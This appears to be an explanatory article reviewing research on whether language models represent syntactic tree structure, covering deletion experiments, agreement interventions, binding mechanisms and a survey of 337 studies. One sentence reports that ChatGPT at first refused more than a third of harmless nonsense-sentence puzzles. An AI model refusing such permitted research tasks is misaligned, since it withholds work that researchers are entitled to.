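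Sentences from newspapers and magazines were harder. According to the *Peer Review File* (2025) released with the article, ChatGPT deleted a constituent in 62 percent of English trials and 47 percent of Chinese ones. With five examples instead of one, the rates rose to 78 and 52 percent. People's answers to these sentences also varied. They deleted nothing in 17 percent of trials and several words that didn't form a constituent in 7 percent.

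The choice of constituent depended on the language. If the example removes a noun phrase directly below a verb phrase, and the new sentence has "for the future" after the verb, two natural ways to copy the deletion are to remove the noun phrase ("the future") or to remove whatever is directly below the verb phrase ("for the future"). People and ChatGPT both preferred the second option in English and the first in Chinese, even when the sentences had identical trees and word order. Native Chinese speakers switched to the English preference when they did the task in English.

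Liu and colleagues also used the deletions to reconstruct whole trees. Suppose a model given 1,000 different examples deletes "the cat" from "John found the cat" 530 times, "found the cat" 440 times and "John found" 30 times. The tree [John [found [the cat]]] contains the first two strings as constituents, so it accounts for 97 percent of the deletions, compared with 56 percent for [[John found] [the cat]]. For each sentence, an algorithm found the tree that accounted for the most deletions. These trees accounted for about 80 percent of the deletions by people and by ChatGPT, and matched the linguists' trees much better than chance.

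### Can word order explain the deletions?

The researchers tested how well different properties distinguished real deletions from random ones, to rule out strategies based on word order. Whether the deleted string was a constituent was usually the best predictor, and a better one than the string's length or starting position. They also trained a network that had GPT-2's design but no previous training on text, using word vectors and positions as input. It did no better than chance after one example, and needed about 100 examples to match ChatGPT and between 500 and 3,000 to match people.

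That baseline is weak because the network knew almost nothing about language. Its failure shows that the task requires prior knowledge, but not that this knowledge takes the form of trees. A better comparison would be a model that had learned which words tend to occur together but not tree structure.

Liberman (2025), in *Latent trees*, objects that sequences of words already contain a lot of information about constituents. In a billion words of medical text, "sickle cell" occurs 10,561 times and "cell anemia" 2,422 times, which correctly suggests the grouping "(sickle cell) anemia". "Rat bile" occurs 203 times and "bile duct" 22,366 times, which suggests "rat (bile duct)". For about 70 years, linguists have used statistics like these to find structure. Such statistics could be a simpler explanation for some of the deletions, though they don't rule out trees in language models.

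The referees raised a related concern, that ChatGPT might have seen the test sentences or their annotated trees during training, so Liu and colleagues tested it on nonsense sentences such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval". At first ChatGPT refused to answer more than a third of the English puzzles. When the example had a structure closer to that of the test sentence, ChatGPT deleted a constituent more than 70 percent of the time. Memorised sentences and counts of particular word pairs can't easily explain this result. Counts of word categories might still explain it, because an article followed by a noun is usually a constituent.

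They also found that people and ChatGPT were more likely to keep a verb and preposition together if the two form a common combination, such as "look at". Treebank annotations don't make this distinction, so ChatGPT was not just applying rules from annotated text. But the finding also fits Liberman's point that common word combinations affect the grouping.

Results on ambiguous sentences raise doubts about whether the deletions reflect the tree a reader builds to understand a sentence. In "The guy caught the rat with a scar", "with a scar" naturally describes the rat, so "the rat with a scar" is a sensible constituent. If "scar" becomes "trap", the phrase "with a trap" more naturally describes how the guy caught the rat. Someone using the tree that fits the meaning should delete "the rat with a trap" less often than "the rat with a scar". Native speakers showed no significant difference, and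 ChatGPT deleted the less sensible constituent slightly more often. Both seem to prefer deleting phrases that could be constituents, but these may not be constituents in the tree that people or models use for comprehension.

### Verbs inside nested clauses

Centre-embedded sentences such as "the keys that the guard holds are old" are a stricter test, because each verb has its own subject. Adding a prepositional phrase gives "the keys that the guard near the cabinets holds are old", in which the noun nearest to "holds" is plural.

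In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested both kinds of sentence on five versions of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), all seven models were nearly perfect on the short version but did worse than chance on the long one, which has only three more words. Accuracy below chance means the models usually preferred the wrong verb form, which is the form the nearest-noun rule gives when there is an attractor. People generally did better than the models on the long sentences.

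Andrew Lampinen replied that the comparison was unfair. The people in the original experiments had received instructions and substantial training on the task, whereas the models had to complete sentences without preparation. When he added two solved examples to the prompt, the smaller of the two language models he tested did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better in almost all the nested conditions. Both improved significantly with eight examples. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

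A handful of examples can't teach a model English agreement from scratch, so the models must have already learned most of it. The examples still helped when Lampinen changed their structures and vocabulary, which makes it less likely that they only taught the models a shortcut for that sentence pattern, such as a fixed order of singular and plural verbs. Poor performance without examples is therefore weak evidence that a model can't handle the structure, though these results don't show how models handle it.

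More recent models do much better even without this kind of help. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested people and five families of models on seven types of difficult sentence. People averaged 28.3 percent. GPT-5 averaged about 94 percent on three of these types, including sentences with two levels of centre-embedding. But it was correct less than half the time on garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards a wrong tree. For example, in "while the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", "the deer" first looks like the object of "hunted" but is the subject of "ran". GPT-5 did considerably better on these sentences when it could reason before answering.

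Models can also do well on centre-embedded sentences by using meaning. Doctors prescribe medicine and mail carriers deliver letters, so a model can often guess who did what without working out the clauses. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compared plausible sentences with implausible ones that had the same structure. The six models it tested did better on the plausible sentences, and the median gap grew with the depth of nesting, up to about 27 percentage points. This suggests that the models combine structure with expectations about meaning, and rely more on those expectations as nesting deepens.

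### Changing the number of a verb

Interventions can show whether a model depends on a piece of grammatical information, but that information may be much simpler than a tree. Subject–verb agreement has received the most attention. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) illustrates causal evidence with a study of agreement by Javier Ferrando and Marta Costa-jussà (2024), who examined Gemma 2B, a small Google model, in English and Spanish.

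The study found that verb agreement depends largely on one attention head, which adds a signal for the subject's number to the vector at the last token, where the model predicts the verb. A small group of neurons in the final feed-forward layers then reads this signal. The signal corresponds to a direction in the vector space that is nearly the same in English and Spanish. When the researchers used the English direction to change the vectors for Spanish sentences, the predicted Spanish verb switched between singular and plural.

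This is strong evidence that the model uses the number signal, but the signal is not a tree. By the time it reaches the last token, some earlier part of the model has already selected the noun that determines the number. Changing the signal therefore doesn't show how the model found the subject. A test of that step would leave the nouns' number alone and change which noun the model treats as the subject. The two interventions should have different effects:

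| Words before the verb | Normal verb | Number signal flipped | "Cabinet(s)" treated as the subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the keys to the cabinet | are | is | is |
| the keys to the cabinets | are | is | are |

Only the second row distinguishes them. If both nouns are plural, changing the subject should not change the verb, but flipping the number still should.

Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found similar sharing across many more languages in the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Aya 23. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into a few active features from a large learned set. Some features tracked grammatical number, gender or tense in many languages at once. When the researchers removed only the shared features, classifiers could identify the grammatical property little better than chance. Changing the features during translation could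 alter the corresponding property in the model's output.

The translation experiment is more important because it shows an effect on the model's output. The first experiment shows only that removing the features stops a classifier from detecting the information. But number, gender and tense are properties of individual words or phrases, so neither experiment shows that the model represents which phrases are nested inside others.

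Other interventions target information closer to tree structure. Arehalli and Linzen (2024), in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, erased information about supertags, labels that encode how a word combines with its neighbours. The supertag of "holds", for example, specifies that it needs a subject on its left and an object on its right. This sharply reduced the models' ability to predict words. The drop was about as large in models trained only on word prediction as in models also trained to produce supertags, so models may use structural information without being trained to label it. However, supertags overlap with simpler properties such as part of speech, and losing those probably caused some of the drop.

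In 2025, Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald studied dependencies that can cross clauses. In both "which keys did the guard lose" and "the keys that the guard lost", the object of the verb appears earlier than usual, leaving a gap after the verb. They swapped part of a model's internal vector between sentences with and without such a gap, and found that a swap learned from one construction often worked on others. The models therefore seem to share a representation of the unfinished dependency across constructions. This representation is more abstract than a feature for plural nouns, but it could record that an object is missing without specifying a position in a full tree.

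### Keeping track of who has what

To understand a text about several people, a model has to bind each person to the right facts. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how models from the Llama and Pythia families do this. In a typical test, the text placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name the city where Alice lived.

Their results fit a simple scheme in which the model adds a tag to each item:

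- vector at the nth name = information about the name + b(n)
- vector at the nth country = information about the country + c(n)

Alice and France have the first tags, b(1) and c(1), and Bob and Thailand have the second. The tags for names and countries are different vectors, but the model pairs those with the same number. A later attention head could then use Alice's tag to find the country with the matching tag.

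To test the scheme, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference b(2) − b(1) by subtracting the vector at the first name from the vector at the second in many texts and averaging the results. The names varied, so information about particular people largely cancelled out and the difference between the tags remained. They added this difference to the vector for Alice and subtracted it from the vector for Bob. The model then tended to answer as though Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the countries' tags had the same effect, while swapping both sets of tags restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same size didn't cause the switch.

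The tags work like roles, and the names and countries like fillers, but the model adds them where Smolensky's tensor products multiply them. Addition would fail if everything went into a single vector, because

Alice + b(1) + Bob + b(2) = Alice + b(2) + Bob + b(1)

A transformer avoids this problem because Alice and Bob each have their own vector. Marcus's treelets also store facts separately and can link them through shared identifiers.

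These tags number the items in a list, though, rather than describe a tree. To represent "the sister of the man who lives in France" as a tree, the model would have to treat "the man who lives in France" as a unit inside the larger phrase. Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments didn't require nesting. Feng and Steinhardt also found that a model used a different, more direct form of binding in a multiple-choice task, so tags aren't the only method.

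In 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger tested nine models on ten binding tasks with longer lists and found that the models combined three ways of retrieving an item. To answer "Who loves tea?", a model can use the position of the matching pair in the list, the word "tea" itself, or a direct pointer to the person.

Swapping vectors between texts can separate these methods. Here is an invented example that follows the logic of their experiments:

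| Position | Text the model reads | Text that supplies the vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ann loves pie | Joe loves figs |
| 2 | Tim loves jam | Ann loves tea |
| 3 | Joe loves tea | Eve loves pie |
| 4 | Eve loves figs | Tim loves jam |

The question for the first text is who loves figs, and the correct answer is Eve. The question for the second is who loves tea, and the correct answer is Ann. Suppose a researcher replaces the vector at the end of the first question with the vector from the end of the second. The model should then answer Tim if the vector contains the position "second pair", Joe if it contains the word "tea", and Ann if it contains a pointer to Ann.

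Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position works well near the beginning and end of a list but becomes unreliable in the middle as the list grows. The models then rely more on the other two methods. A formula combining all three predicted the models' output probabilities with 95 percent agreement. So the models' position labels blur together instead of giving each fact a precise address, much as Smolensky's roles interfere when there are too many of them, and the content of the items helps to tell them apart. The same mixture of methods could help explain why models do better on nested sentences with plausible meanings, but the binding experiments didn't test nested clauses.

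### The evidence from 337 articles

Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles on grammar in transformers, with more than 3,000 results between them. They selected the articles from 636 candidates published by the end of July 2025. On the BLiMP grammar test, the models averaged 72 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. They did best on formal grammar, and every type of agreement had a median above 85 percent. They did worse on several phenomena that involve both grammar and meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to.

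In a statistical analysis of 1,557 other accuracy scores covering 113 languages, scores for hierarchical structure were below average, while scores for agreement and parts of speech were above average. The analysis accounted for the type of model and how well digital resources covered each language. The hierarchical structure category includes many different tests, so its lower scores may partly reflect the choice of sentences. Still, strong results on agreement don't show that a model handles tree structure well.

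Results from probes were more favourable. Of 147 studies that used them, 85 percent reported finding grammatical information in the models' vectors. But these results varied little between types of grammar, even though the models' performance varied a lot. Ananth Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared 32 models and found that how well a probe could read syntax from a model's vectors did not predict how well the model did on tests of syntax.

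Only 19 percent of the studies in the review used interventions, 69 percent covered only English, and 30 percent of all results came from BERT. Positive findings are also easier to publish than negative ones, which may have raised the success rates. The review supports the claim that transformers learn a good deal of grammar, but provides much less evidence about how large GPT-style models use it.

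In seven models with public weights, Kryvosheieva and colleagues identified the individual units that respond most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Disabling these units made the models worse at the corresponding grammar. Several types of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between determiner and noun, relied on overlapping sets of units. This suggests a general mechanism for agreement, though the units could carry features such as number without encoding the tree that connects the words.

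Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than those in most earlier work. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same grammatical structure but different meanings to get a vector that mainly captured the structure. Subtracting it from a sentence's vector made that vector much less similar to those of other sentences with the same structure. This partly separated structure from meaning. But they measured only the similarity between internal vectors, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model's output depends on the structure.

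Researchers can also intervene by changing the training text. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited* trained models on about as much language as a child hears, after removing different kinds of information from the text. Removing syntactic information damaged the models' representations of verbs more than removing information about which words occur together. This fits the idea that the structure of the sentences a verb appears in helps to reveal its meaning. For example, "the guard said that the thief left" suggests that "said" is about communication, even to someone who doesn't know the word. The result concerns how models learn verbs and doesn't show that a trained model builds a tree each time it processes a sentence.

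Some evidence also suggests that language models lack human-like structure. In "the keys that the guard said the thief took", "keys" is the object of "took", which is in a clause inside another clause. Many linguists think that a displaced phrase stops at the edge of each clause it moves through. People find such sentences easier to process when a clause edge, rather than a complex noun phrase, comes between the displaced phrase and its original position. *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models* found no such advantage in three GPT-style models and concluded that they relied on shallow statistical cues. But a person has to hold the displaced phrase in memory, and a stop along the way may refresh it. A transformer can attend directly to the earlier word, so it could track the same dependency without the stop.
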